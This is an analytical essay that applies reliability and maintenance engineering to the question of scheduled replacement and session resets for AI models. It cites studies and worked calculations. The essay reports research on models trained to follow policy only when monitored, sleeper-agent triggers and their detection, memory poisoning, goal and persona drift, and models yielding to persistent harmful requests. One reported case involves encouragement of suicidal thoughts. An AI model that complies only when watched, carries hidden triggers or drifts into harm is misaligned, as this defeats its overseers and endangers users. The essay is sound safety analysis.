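Researchers deliberately trained the hidden triggers into the 2024 models, so those models showed that a trigger can survive safety training, but not that one would arise by itself. Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026), in *Training Natural Schemers*, came closer to ordinary training. They gave the language model Kimi K2.6 a goal of helping as many people as possible over time, a habit of treating rules as means to an end, and knowledge of how oversight works. No training example showed it behaving differently when unobserved. They then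 used reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, to train it to follow company policies that limited how much it could help.

In one task the model was a sales agent that had to push an expensive plan on customers who needed only the free one. Every training episode was monitored, so a model that complied only when watched earned the same reward as one that always complied. After training, the sales agent pushed the expensive plan when it was monitored and still recommended the free one when it wasn't. Across three tasks, the average gap between compliance with and without monitoring grew from between 1 and 18 percentage points before this training to between 43 and 95 points after it.

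The result has limits. After the same training, a comparison model without the implanted goals showed no such behaviour in two of the three tasks, and only some in the third. The team also worded the requests to produce as much of this reasoning as possible at the start. The effect appeared fully in one other model and partly in another, but not in the Nemotron models.

A model that breaks the rules only when unmonitored would also have a misleadingly clean record, because nobody records its violations. Unlike the date-triggered model, it can start breaking them on its first unmonitored day, and its rate of violations need not change with age. A successor from the same training process could easily have the same fault, so replacing the model would not provide an independent second chance.

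Inspection would be better than either a schedule or a track record if it could find these faults. Anthropic's follow-up study tested simple detectors that read a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. A detector built from a single pair of answers to the question "Are you a helpful AI?" had an AUROC of 99.3%, which is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen dangerous prompt above a randomly chosen safe one. However, the best of 1,000 detectors built from random directions reached 95.3%, which suggests that the signal was unusually easy to find. Anthropic warns that this may be because of how the researchers inserted the fault.

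The detector also recognises when the model is about to misbehave, but not that it has a dormant fault. It flagged coding questions dated 2024 and rated those dated 2023 as safe, so it would have given no warning before 2024 unless someone had tested the model with a later date. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that may do better. On a rebuilt sleeper agent whose trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, it ranked a group of deployment-related phrases first, although none of them set off the hidden behaviour. An inspector could use that ranking to start looking for the trigger before it appears in use.

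### Faults that arise in service and stay hidden

Acquired faults make a stronger case for scheduled replacement. Suppose a system starts without faults and picks them up at rate λ, for example when it reads a document that plants a false instruction in its memory. Each fault does nothing visible at first and then causes harm at rate ν. Both rates are constant, so neither stage involves ageing.

The hazard of harm still rises with a system's age. A new system cannot cause this kind of harm until it has picked up a fault, so its hazard starts at zero. After that, the hazard is ν times the share of surviving systems that carry a fault, and that share grows. With λ = 0.02 and ν = 0.5 a month, the hazard is 0.008 after one month and 0.019 after six, and it levels off at 0.02. Engineers use the same two-stage model to schedule restarts of long-running servers, a practice called software rejuvenation.

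*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives an AI example. It examines how, after an agent has proposed or carried out a prohibited action, the context accumulated in a session can sustain unsafe behaviour while the weights stay fixed. A fault of this kind would last as long as the context, and resetting the session would remove it.

The benefit of a schedule depends on how long faults stay dormant. The table shows harmful incidents per year among 100 systems that acquire faults at a rate of 0.02 a month, assuming the operator also replaces any system that causes harm.

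| Average time from fault to harm | No schedule | T = 6 months | T = 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 24.0 | 23.9 | 23.2 |
| 2 months | 23.1 | 16.2 | 5.1 |
| 20 months | 17.1 | 3.2 | 0.6 |

Replacement every six months prevents more than four-fifths of the harm from faults that lie dormant for 20 months on average, but almost none of the harm from faults that cause it within a day.

Safety engineers have a standard formula for the time that a system spends with a hidden fault. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, explain it with a storage tank that has a separate shutdown system to stop it from overflowing. If the shutdown system fails, nothing happens until the tank overfills, so the operator tests it at regular intervals. The chance that it has failed by time t is 1 − R(t), and averaging this over an interval of length T gives the share of time it spends faulty:

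1 − (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ R(t) dt

If faults arise at a constant rate λ, then R(t) = e^(−λt), where R(t) is now the chance of having no fault rather than of having caused no harm. The share of time spent faulty is

1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT) ≈ λT/2

The approximation holds when λT is small, because a fraction of about λT of the intervals then contain a fault, which arises on average about halfway through. With λ = 0.02 a month, a system spends 5.8% of its time faulty if the operator resets it every six months, and 1.0% if every month.

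Nobody can repair a fault until the tank operator's test finds it, but clearing a context or a memory store removes a fault even if nobody knows it is there.

The formula applies when only a reset ends a fault, as when nobody traces the harm back to the system. If each faulty system causes an incident every two months on average, 100 systems have about 35 incidents a year with six-month resets and 6 with monthly resets. Without resets, nearly all the systems would eventually be faulty, and the total would approach 600 a year.

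But some agents may recover on their own, which *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* also studies. If faults clear at a rate ρ, the share of faulty systems levels off at λ / (λ + ρ) instead of approaching 100%, so a reset removes fewer faults.

### Faults that survive the reset

These gains require the reset to remove the fault. If a fraction p of systems have a built-in fault that comes back with every reset, the average share of time spent faulty cannot fall below p, however frequent the resets. If every system has such a fault, resets do not reduce that share at all. With p = 10% and acquired faults at the earlier rate, systems are faulty 15.2% of the time on average with six-month resets and 10.9% with monthly resets.

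Acquired faults can survive too. A false instruction in a memory store outlasts a session reset, and an agent that starts afresh may pick up the same bad idea from other agents that still hold it. Suppose each fault has a probability s of surviving a reset. In the long run, the chance that a system is already faulty at the start of an interval is

q = s(1 − e^(−λT)) / (1 − se^(−λT))

The share of time spent faulty is then 1 − (1 − q)(1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT). For λ = 0.02 a month this gives:

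| Chance that a fault survives a reset | Faulty time, T = 6 months | Faulty time, T = 1 month |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.8% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 15% | 2.9% |
| 90% | 53% | 16% |
| 100% | Approaches 100% | Approaches 100% |

A weak reset is still useful if the operator repeats it often, because a fault has to survive every reset to persist. A monthly reset with a 50% chance of removing a fault leaves less faulty time than a perfect reset every six months. Repetition is useless only if the reset can never remove the fault.

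### Which effect is stronger

Replacing a model can remove acquired faults and bring in a new built-in one. The two effects fit into one equation if both kinds of fault cause harm at the same rate ν and the operator notices the harm. Let p be the chance that a system with no incidents so far is faulty. New faults push p up at the rate λ(1 − p), and the removal of systems that cause harm pulls it down at the rate νp(1 − p). Together these give

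dp/dt = (1 − p)(λ − νp)

If λ is smaller than ν, p moves steadily towards λ/ν, whatever its starting value. With λ = 0.02 and ν = 0.5, that level is 4%. Scheduled replacement then helps if fewer than 4% of new systems are faulty, because survivors become riskier with age, and does harm if more than 4% are faulty, because survivors become safer.

If 1% of new systems are faulty, for example, six-month replacement cuts incidents among 100 positions from about 23 a year to 18. If 10% are faulty, it raises them from about 26 to 37. At exactly 4%, the schedule makes no difference. An operator therefore has to compare how often new models arrive faulty with how often old ones develop faults. A hazard curve that combines both kinds of fault does not give the two rates separately.

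If built-in faults never show during service, a model with a clean record is as likely to have one as a new model is, so the operator loses no useful evidence about such faults by retiring the old model. Replacement would still clear any faults the old model had acquired. The possibility of a treacherous model therefore weakens the case for keeping a model because of its clean record, but it doesn't make the successor any more trustworthy.

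The choice is easier for session and memory resets because the operator keeps the same weights instead of drawing a new model from the mix, so what it has learned about the model still applies. A million sessions on one set of weights all test the same model, and clearing each session after a day does not erase their combined evidence. The mixture result is thus an argument against replacing AI models on a schedule, while the two-stage model is an argument for regularly clearing contexts and memories, provided that faults build up there and the reset removes them.

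## Maintenance records from aircraft and long-running software

Only failure records can show which equipment meets the mathematical conditions for scheduled replacement to help. The best-known records come from airlines, which used to overhaul aircraft parts at fixed ages. According to WBDG, a US guide to building design, this practice assumed that more frequent overhauls gave better protection against failure, so engineers only had to find the right age limit. In 1961, according to Reliabilityweb's *U.S. Navy Analysis of Submarine Maintenance Data*, a task force of US airlines and their regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), reported that "reliability and overhaul time control are not necessarily directly associated topics".

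### Six patterns of ageing

Nowlan and Heap (1978), in *Reliability-Centered Maintenance*, set out the evidence for the US Department of Defense. Both worked for United Airlines, which had been lengthening its overhaul intervals and wanted to know whether older equipment failed more often. For each type of item, the airline's analysts plotted the hazard rate against the time since manufacture, overhaul or repair. Reliable's *The Six Failure Patterns*, a guide to the report, describes the six shapes they found:

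| Pattern | Hazard rate as the item ages | Share of items | Typical of |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Bathtub curve | 4% | |
| B | Constant or slowly rising, then pronounced wear-out | 2% | Piston engines |
| C | Gradually rising, with no identifiable wear-out age | 5% | Turbine engines |
| D | Low when new, then a quick rise to a constant level | D, E and F together: 89% | |
| E | Constant | | |
| F | High when new, then constant or very slowly rising | | Electronic equipment |

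The bathtub curve, which many engineers considered typical, fitted one item in 25. The 89% of items in patterns D, E and F had no wear-out phase, and Nowlan and Heap concluded that an age limit could not improve their performance. For complex items, scheduled overhaul often raised the failure rate, because taking a working machine apart and reassembling it brought back early failures.

Marshall and Proschan's results imply that the conclusion is slightly too strong for pattern D. An item whose hazard rises early and then stays level is "new better than used", so replacing it at any age prevents some failures. Suppose the hazard climbs steadily from zero to 0.1 a year over the first three months and then stays there. Replacement every five years prevents only about 2% of failures. Replacement every three months prevents about half, but takes some 80 planned replacements for each failure prevented.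 Replacing an engine part that often would be unreasonable, but resetting an AI session that often might not be, because a reset costs much less. Hidden faults also produce pattern D in the two-stage model, so it may be the most relevant of the six patterns for contexts and memory stores.

### The rule for time-based tasks

In reliability-centred maintenance, the method Nowlan and Heap described, engineers choose a task for each item based on evidence about how that item fails. Their report lists four tasks: inspecting an item for signs of a coming failure, overhauling it before a maximum age, discarding it before a maximum age, and looking for failures the crew hasn't noticed.

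According to Reliabilityweb, the US Navy's submarine engineers, who adopted the method, accept a time-based task only if the failure comes from wear or age, it becomes more likely at an identifiable age, and a large share of the items survive to that age. Reliable adds that an overhaul must be able to restore the item's original resistance to failure.

Nowlan and Heap set a different standard for parts whose failure would be critical. Mechanics may discard such a part at a fixed age if test data show that no failures are expected before then. A term limit meant to prevent an AI catastrophe would be closest to this "safe-life" limit. It would need tests that establish a safe period, but a model that behaves well while waiting for an opportunity to cause harm could pass them at any time in its service.

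### A check from submarines

The Navy's analysis covered 52 types of submarine component, from the ship's whistle to turbine generators. For each year of age, the engineers divided the number of failures by the number of components that had served at that age while records were being kept. According to Reliabilityweb, 71% of the component types had a constant failure rate after their early years. Another 12% wore out at an identifiable age, and the remaining 17% became steadily more likely to fail throughout their lives. The share with a constant failure rate after the early years was 89% in the United data, 92% in a 1973 study of aircraft and 77% in a 1982 study of Navy surface ships.

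The Navy cancelled many overhauls as a result. Mechanics on Trident submarines, for example, had replaced the torpedo tubes' hydraulic cylinders every 160 months. Reliabilityweb reports that the cylinders' failure rate did not rise with age, and that regular pressure and timing tests could detect a deteriorating cylinder early enough to repair it. An engineer eliminated the scheduled replacement, which saved an estimated $2.3 million over the life of the submarine class.

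These figures depend partly on how the engineers defined "constant". They counted a component as wearing out steadily only if its yearly failure rate rose by more than 0.3 percentage points a year and age explained at least 10% of the variation. A component just below the first threshold would still be wearing out, but its yearly failure rate would take more than 33 years to rise from 10% to 20%, which is slow enough to ignore on a submarine.

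Earlier maintenance also affected the records. One component, a desurger, contains a rubber bladder that begins to fail much more often at 133 months. When the engineers restarted the desurger's age after every repair that renewed it, the curve rose sharply at that point. When they restarted it only after scheduled overhauls, as they did in most of their analyses, the curve rose gently because many desurgers counted as old had newer parts inside. Patched AI systems raise the same problem, since an analyst who counts age from the original release will mix old faults with recently repaired ones.

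Early failures can also be missing from the records. Only 8% of the submarine components showed infant mortality, compared with most of the items in the two aircraft studies. But the Navy tests its vessels at length before they enter service, and the database does not include failures from that period.

Because scheduled replacement ends a component's record at the age of replacement, the engineers could not project failure rates beyond the ages they had observed. Reliabilityweb calls the Navy's savings "cost avoidance" for this reason. The engineers did have some evidence from longer service. Most of the components without wear-out had once been overhauled twice as often, and failure rates had not risen when the Navy extended many intervals in the early 1980s.

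Neither United nor the Navy studied a random sample of equipment, and both counted types of item rather than failures, so the 89% figure is no guide to the odds that an AI system does not wear out. The figure is also compatible with old aircraft being harder to keep flying than new ones. RAND's *Aging Aircraft* reports that earlier studies consistently found maintenance workloads growing as aircraft aged, though few had looked at ageing components. The records do support requiring an engineer who wants an age limit to show that the item in question wears out.

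### Software that decays while it runs

A program's instructions do not wear out, but its internal state changes as it reserves memory, opens files and updates counters. If it fails to release memory when a task ends, less remains for the next task. Small rounding errors can also add up over millions of calculations. Engineers call the resulting decline software ageing. It can slow a program, make it freeze or crash, or corrupt its results.

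Planned restarts are a preventive remedy for long-running software. In *Software rejuvenation*, Huang, Kintala and colleagues (1995) defined rejuvenation as stopping a program gracefully and immediately restarting it in a clean internal state, preferably when it has little work to do. They worked at AT&T Bell Laboratories and described using the method on a system that collected telephone billing data.

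Their model has four states:

- **Robust:** the program has just started and is not yet liable to fail from ageing.
- **Failure-probable:** the program still works, but its state has decayed enough for it to fail.
- **Failed:** the program has crashed or frozen, and the operator must repair it.
- **Rejuvenating:** the operator has stopped the program in order to restart it.

A program moves from the robust state to the failure-probable state after a random time. It then either fails or goes through a planned restart, and both return it to the robust state. The planned restart is usually less disruptive, for example because it takes a minute at night instead of an hour at midday.

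Dohi, Goševa-Popstojanova and Trivedi, in *Analysis of Software Cost Models with Rejuvenation*, calculated how long to wait before restarting a program once it enters the failure-probable state. If the hazard in that state rises with time, it may be best to wait for a certain period before restarting. If the hazard is constant, as Huang and colleagues assumed, the operator can do no better than to restart either as soon as the program enters that state or not at all, depending on the costs.

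This result assumes that the operator can observe the change of state. An operator who can't has to measure time from the last restart. The hazard rises with that time, as it does with hidden faults, so a regular schedule can be worthwhile.

### A missile battery and an airliner

The Patriot air-defence system provides a measured case. Its computer counted time in tenths of a second from the moment it started, and lost a little precision whenever it converted the count for use in a calculation. The error grew in proportion to the running time. It mattered because the computer used the time to predict where an incoming missile would appear next, and the radar then looked only in that area. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US government's audit office, gives the size of the error:

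| Hours since restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the search area (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The clock error in a Patriot missile battery grew the longer the system ran, and after about 20 hours it was large enough to put the target outside the search area. On 25 February 1991, a battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia had been running for more than 100 hours when an Iraqi Scud missile approached. The battery did not track the missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. A restart, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock error to zero.

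The Army had Israeli data from two weeks earlier that showed a 20% shift in the search area after eight hours. It could have extrapolated from this to the 20-hour limit, but officials assumed that nobody ran the system for so long and did not make the calculation. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. American commanders had also chosen not to attach data recorders to their own batteries because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. Users could easily have followed a rule to restart every few hours, but someone had to measure the decay before the Army could set one.

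The Boeing 787 had a similar fault, which laboratory testing revealed before it caused an accident. Each of the aircraft's main generators has a control unit with a software counter that overflows after 248 days of continuous power. The unit then shuts down into a safe mode. If an airline had switched on all four units at the same time, they would all shut down at the same time, and the aircraft would lose its alternating-current power, even in flight. The FAA ordered airlines to switch off each aircraft's electrical power at least every 120 days (Federal Register, 2015). It estimated that each shutdown would take one hour of labour and cost $85.

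This is a true term limit: a regulator set a fixed age, and airlines had to comply whether or not an aircraft showed any sign of trouble. The limit was easy to justify because the engineers knew the mechanism and the exact age of failure, and could choose an interval of less than half that age. The example also shows that redundancy can fail when components are the same age. Having four generators protects against independent failures, but not against an overflow that happens in all four at once because their counters started together. Copies of an AI agent that start together and accumulate the same kind of state could have the same weakness, and staggering their resets would be a simple precaution.

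In both cases the restart removed the accumulated error but left the design fault in place, so the error began to grow again immediately. Only new software could remove the fault. The Army's corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) replaced the 120-day rule with a requirement to install new software in the control units. A session reset is the AI counterpart of the restart, and it also leaves built-in faults in place.

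### Ageing in systems that serve language models

A language model runs inside a serving engine, a program that loads the model's weights onto a graphics processor (GPU), queues users' requests and returns the answers. *Characterizing Software Aging in GPU-Based LLM Serving Systems* (Cotroneo and Cukic, June 2026) tested whether these engines age, using one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in six runs of 36 hours each.

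The main comparison was between three set-ups. The first ran V1, the newer version of the widely used open-source engine vLLM, on its own. The second ran vLLM's older V0 engine inside Triton, a more general server from the chip maker Nvidia. The third was a simple server built from the PyTorch and Hugging Face libraries, which handled one request at a time. Two further runs swapped the vLLM versions, with V0 on its own and V1 inside Triton, and a third repeated the simple server's test at a low load. In the main runs, the researchers sent requests at 85% of the highest rate that each engine could sustain.

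Cotroneo and Cukic tracked about 34 measurements per run, including memory use, response time and the share of dropped requests. A program's memory use is almost the same as it was five seconds earlier, so thousands of readings contain much less information than the same number of independent ones, and a standard test would find trends that are not there. They therefore used a version of the Mann–Kendall test, which checks whether later readings tend to be higher than earlier ones, with a correction for this dependence. They also estimated each trend's slope and counted the trend as real only if the test was positive and the slope's 95% confidence interval excluded zero. Because they ran about 200 such tests, they applied a further correction to limit the share of false alarms.

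Every set-up leaked memory:

| Set-up | Requests per second | Growth in private memory per hour |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM V1 alone | 2.55 | 1.8 KB |
| vLLM V1 inside Triton | 1.75 | 5.9 KB |
| vLLM V0 alone | 0.80 | 13 KB |
| Simple server, overloaded | 0.17 | 31 KB |
| Simple server, low load | 0.05 | 103 KB |
| vLLM V0 inside Triton | 2.17 | 157 KB |

Even the worst set-up would need about nine months to leak one gigabyte. Users would have noticed nothing, because response times and dropped requests barely changed in all the main runs. The clearest exception was vLLM V1 alone, whose typical response time rose by about 2% over the 36 hours. GPU memory use showed no significant trend in any set-up.

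The simple server leaked memory faster at low load than when overloaded, which suggests that the leak depends more on elapsed time than on the number of requests. If so, hours since the last restart would be a better measure of this kind of age than requests served. Memory rose smoothly in the other vLLM set-ups, but with V0 inside Triton it stayed level for long periods and then jumped by several megabytes. Cotroneo and Cukic consider this set-up the most likely to show unlimited memory growth over several days.

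The finding that leaks exist is firmer than the ranking of the set-ups. Each set-up had only one run, so the exact rates are uncertain. For vLLM V1, the confidence interval is 0.7 to 23.8 KB an hour, and it doesn't account for variation between runs. The vLLM set-ups also used three different releases, so it is hard to say how much of the difference comes from the engine's design.

*Software Aging in LLM-Generated Applications* (Santos, Vitagliano and colleagues, 2026) ran web services written by language models for 48 hours and found rising memory use in most of them. Comparable services written by people showed similar trends, some of them stronger. The study tested code that models write, so it provides no evidence about whether the models themselves age.

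All six of Cotroneo and Cukic's runs used the same weights, yet the leak rates differed by a factor of nearly 90. The leak must therefore come mainly from the software around the model, so retiring the model would not fix it. Restarting the engine would release the memory, but the leak would then start again.

The study also gives no hazard rate, because none of the engines crashed during the runs. It measured only a possible cause of failure. Most importantly, it provides no evidence about misalignment, because the researchers recorded memory, speed and dropped requests but did not examine whether the model followed its instructions less faithfully as the engine aged. An engine that runs out of memory may slow down or crash, but that is no reason to expect the model inside it to adopt a different goal.

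Restarting the engine does not by itself reset a session. Many applications store the conversation elsewhere and resend it with each request, so a newly restarted engine can immediately process a context that is days old. Notes that an agent has saved to disk also survive the restart.

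## Experiments on long conversations and long agent runs

An old context is a problem only if the model behaves worse when reading it. The weights stay fixed during a session, so if behaviour worsens, the cause must be the accumulated text or a change in what users ask for.

### Three curves and what they mean for a session limit

As a session gets longer, the share of bad replies could climb steadily, rise and level off, or jump early and stay high. The table gives a made-up example of each, with the average share of bad replies if every session ends after T turns.

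| Curve | T = 5 | T = 50 | T = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth, reaching 20% at turn 100 | 0.5% | 5% | 10% |
| Levelling off at 20%, mostly within ten turns | 7% | 18% | 19% |
| Jump from zero to 20% after turn 5 | 0% | 18% | 19% |

If the share of bad replies grows steadily, halving the limit halves the average share. With the other two curves, cutting the limit from 100 turns to 50 barely lowers the average, because most of the turns still come after the rise. To help, the limit would have to be about as short as the rise, which may be too short for the work. These shares are not hazard rates, because a session can continue after its first bad reply and produce many more.

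### How a growing context can change behaviour

A language model generates each new token by weighting the earlier tokens in its context, a step called attention. The weights add up to one, so each token gets a smaller share on average in a longer context. Instructions of 500 tokens make up half of a 1,000-token context but only 1% of a 50,000-token one. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found significant drift from instructions within eight rounds of conversation and proposed this "attention decay" as one cause.

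Length alone predicts behaviour poorly. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) padded agents' contexts to between 1,000 and 200,000 tokens. At a given length, some models refused more requests and others refused fewer.

A model also tends to continue patterns in the text before it, including its own earlier replies. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) compared this tendency with distance from the instructions as explanations for drift. The agent managed a simulated share portfolio with the goal of cutting the portfolio's emissions, but was instructed to pursue profit for a while first. When the researchers replaced the profit phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token, drift was much weaker in almost every case. When they kept the phase but replaced the agent's replies with random strings, drift grew with the number of those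 replies.

Arike and colleagues call this second result only suggestive, because most of the correlations behind it are not statistically significant. They also count it as drift when an agent cannot trade because it is copying random strings, even though the agent has not adopted another goal.

Serval (2026) describes a simpler test in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*. The language model Qwen3-8B processed a list of records one at a time and numbered each of them. About 100 steps in, Serval added ten to one number in the model's own history. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number.

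Harmful answers in the context can lead susceptible models into broader misbehaviour, but their presence alone is not enough. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) found that this happened when the prompt presented the answers as behaviour to continue, rather than as evidence to consult. A model's own replies are the most natural example of behaviour to continue. If it partly answers a harmful question at turn 5, that answer is still in the context at turn 50 as an example of how the assistant behaves in this conversation.

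The accumulated text may also change the character the model plays. Developers train a model to act as a helpful assistant, but the same weights can produce many other characters, and a conversation can shift the model towards one of them. Researchers call this persona drift.

### A user who keeps asking

Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, tested how three open-weight models respond when a user keeps pursuing a harmful request after a refusal. They used two requests, one for specialised medical advice and one for information about building weapons. A second copy of the same model played the user, and an automated classifier, Llama Guard 4, judged every reply safe or unsafe.

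They counted depth in messages, so the assistant's sixth reply comes at depth 11 and its 51st at depth 101. Up to depth 11, they generated two alternatives for every message and followed all 2,048 resulting paths, with ten random seeds. For depth 101, they sampled 2,500 conversations for each model and request. The table shows the share of safe replies.

| Model | Request | First reply | Depth 11 | Depth 101 |
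|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Averaged over the six rows, the safe share fell by about nine percentage points per reply up to the sixth reply, and by about 0.4 points per reply after that. Ending these conversations after 25 replies instead of 50 would therefore prevent little of the decline. A limit of two or three replies would prevent most of it, but the assistant would be nearly useless, and a determined user could open a new session.

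Salmani and Lewis ran the user's messages through the same classifier to check whether the decline occurred because the user asked for worse things as the conversation went on. The share of safe user messages generally rose, and after depth 30 to 40 it was near or above 50% for much of the conversation, while the assistant's replies kept getting worse. More openly harmful requests therefore cannot explain the decline. But a message that the classifier labels safe can still pursue the original request, for instance by referring back to an earlier answer, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the accumulated context.

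The study used one automated judge, two requests and three fairly small models, and Salmani and Lewis present it as a proof of concept. It also had no comparison group of equally long conversations without pressure. The rates measure how these models respond to persistence and may be a poor guide to how they behave in an ordinary long session.

### Evidence that drift levels off

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Drift No More?* that drift usually levels off. In one of their tests, a model repeatedly rewrote a passage as three formal bullet points while the user pushed for a chattier style. In another, models played customers with a fixed aim, such as exchanging a keyboard. At each turn t, the researchers measured Dₜ, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the tested model's next-token probabilities and those of a reference model, GPT-4.1. The divergence is zero when the probabilities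 match and grows as they differ more.

They describe its path with a recurrence, a formula that gives each turn's value from the previous one:

Dₜ₊₁ = Dₜ + g(Dₜ) + ηₜ − δₜ

Here g(Dₜ) is the systematic change, ηₜ is bounded noise and δₜ is the effect of a reminder. If g is always positive, drift grows without limit. If g turns negative once D is large, for example because the model picks up parts of the context that still state the goal, D settles around an equilibrium. To estimate that equilibrium, the researchers fitted a straight line to the turn-by-turn changes:

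Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ = a + bDₜ

The expected change is zero at D* = −a/b, which is 14.8 for Llama-3.1-70B (a = 15.5, b = −1.05). The slope b was negative for every model, which Dongre and colleagues interpret as a force that pulls the model back towards its goal.

The negative slope is weaker evidence than it appears. If divergence varied randomly around a constant average, with each turn independent of the last, the fit would give b = −1, because an unusually high value tends to be followed by a lower one. The estimate for Llama-3.1-70B is close to −1. A slow upward trend with enough noise would also give a negative slope.

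The simulated customers provide more direct evidence. Their divergence from GPT-4.1 stayed within a narrow range from early turns to late ones. But the conversations lasted only about eight to ten turns, so they cannot rule out a slow rise in divergence over hundreds of turns. A model can also word its replies differently from GPT-4.1 while still pursuing the right goal.

Conversations between two copies of one model also tend towards a characteristic end point. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics and turned each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and style. The debates started out alike and moved apart, and each model's final replies clustered in their own region. Repeated runs of selected models ended in similar regions. They measured style and content, not harm. If such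 an end point were harmful, a reset would only postpone it, because the new conversation would tend to reach it too.

### Goals and errors over long agent runs

Research on goal drift in agents starts with the portfolio experiment by Arike and colleagues. They score drift by comparing the fraction of its budget that an agent invests in stocks that fit its goal with the fraction it invests in them during an undisturbed run. A score of 0 means no drift, and 1 is the maximum.

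In one test, simulated emails and news articles pressured the agent to depart from its goal. When the goal was stated plainly, agents told to cut emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37, and agents told to pursue profit scored between 0.51 and 0.93. A more emphatic instruction reduced drift significantly in every case. The wording of the first message therefore made a large difference, and a session limit would not change that.

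In the test with a temporary profit phase, all four models drifted more after a longer phase. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, although it was slightly too slow to sell some after a phase of 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens. Of the results described here, this test's come closest to showing steady growth in drift. However, a longer phase also meant that the agent had spent more time pursuing a different goal on instruction, and the test with the repeated token suggests that the same number of tokens without that history would have caused much less drift.

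Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the pressure test in *Inherited Goal Drift* and found near-zero drift in newer models over 30 steps, though several drifted after taking over a context in which another agent had already drifted. Coding agents are still easier to push away from their instructions. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) tested GPT-5 mini, Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 with pressure that appealed to a safety-related value, such as security. The pressure made the agents break their instructions significantly more often. The number of steps also mattered, but much less consistently. For these agents, the content of the environment seems to predict risk better than running time does.

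Ordinary mistakes can follow a different hazard curve from goal drift, and the curve can vary by type of mistake within the same session. Serval measured a separate hazard rate for each type as Qwen3-8B worked through 400 steps without an adversary. The model had to number each record, add two figures and flag any record it had seen before. The hazard rate for errors in flagging repeats rose from 0.0019 per step in the first half to 0.011 in the second. The error rate for the sums was roughly stable, and the model made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps.

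Part of the rise came from the task itself, because repeats 150 or 300 steps apart can occur only late in a run. For repeats 5 or 40 steps apart, the model missed no more in the second half than in the first. But false alarms rose from 1 in about 3,900 new records to 39 in about 3,700, perhaps because the model had more old records to confuse with new ones. The numbering gave no reason to limit such a run, so an operator who wanted a limit would have to decide which error matters.

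### Persona drift without an adversary

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured persona drift in three open-weight models. They had each model play up to 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded its internal activations. The difference between the average activations for these roles and for the default assistant gave a direction, the Assistant Axis, along which they could track drift during a conversation.

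They then simulated conversations of up to 15 turns on four kinds of topic. The models stayed close to the assistant character when helping with coding or writing. They moved far from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, even though the simulated users were not trying to break any safeguard.

The researchers gave a model a role in the first turn and asked it a harmful question in the second. When its first reply was further from the assistant character, the model tended to give more harmful answers, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. In one longer conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B was cautious at first but ended by encouraging suicidal thoughts.

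The content of the latest user message influenced where the next reply fell on the axis more than the length of the conversation did. It explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the reply's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply. In one case, a few practical questions brought a model that had been giving unethical advice back to the assistant range. It then refused the next harmful request in half of the reruns. A wearing part does not recover like this, so the model is closer to the windscreen, where the danger depends on what hits it, except that earlier turns also influence what the user says next. Lu and colleagues tested no frontier models and simulated all the users, so real conversations with leading models may differ.

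In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested frontier models using real coding sessions without an adversary. They copied the context at 12 points in one session of 1,242 user turns, asked the model an unrelated question in each copy, such as what its favourite programming language was, and then discarded the copy so the question could not affect the session. As a control, they asked the same question after meaningless filler of the same length.

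A model would typically deny having preferences after the filler, but might simply answer "Python" after real coding work. On a 0-to-3 scale of how closely answers matched the trained assistant style, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real work than after the filler.

The gap appears as a jump in this curve. It was often present at the first point the researchers measured, and it persisted instead of growing. Text from unrelated sessions, or from real sessions in shuffled order, had a comparable effect, so the shift seems to come from the kind of text in the context rather than from a long history of one session. To prevent the shift, a limit would have to end the session before the first measured point, and the data do not show how much earlier the change began. The contexts were also only about 30,000 characters long, a small part of a full session, so the flat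 curve is weak evidence about much longer contexts.

Naming a favourite language is not misaligned behaviour. In chats without tools, the shift did lead models to break simple formatting rules and write longer answers. But the experiment provides no evidence that a long coding session makes a frontier model pursue a different goal.

### Whether a reminder can replace a reset

A reminder restates the instructions near the end of the context and leaves everything else in place, so in maintenance terms it is a partial repair rather than a replacement. If reminders worked as well as resets, operators could avoid many of the drawbacks of a session limit.

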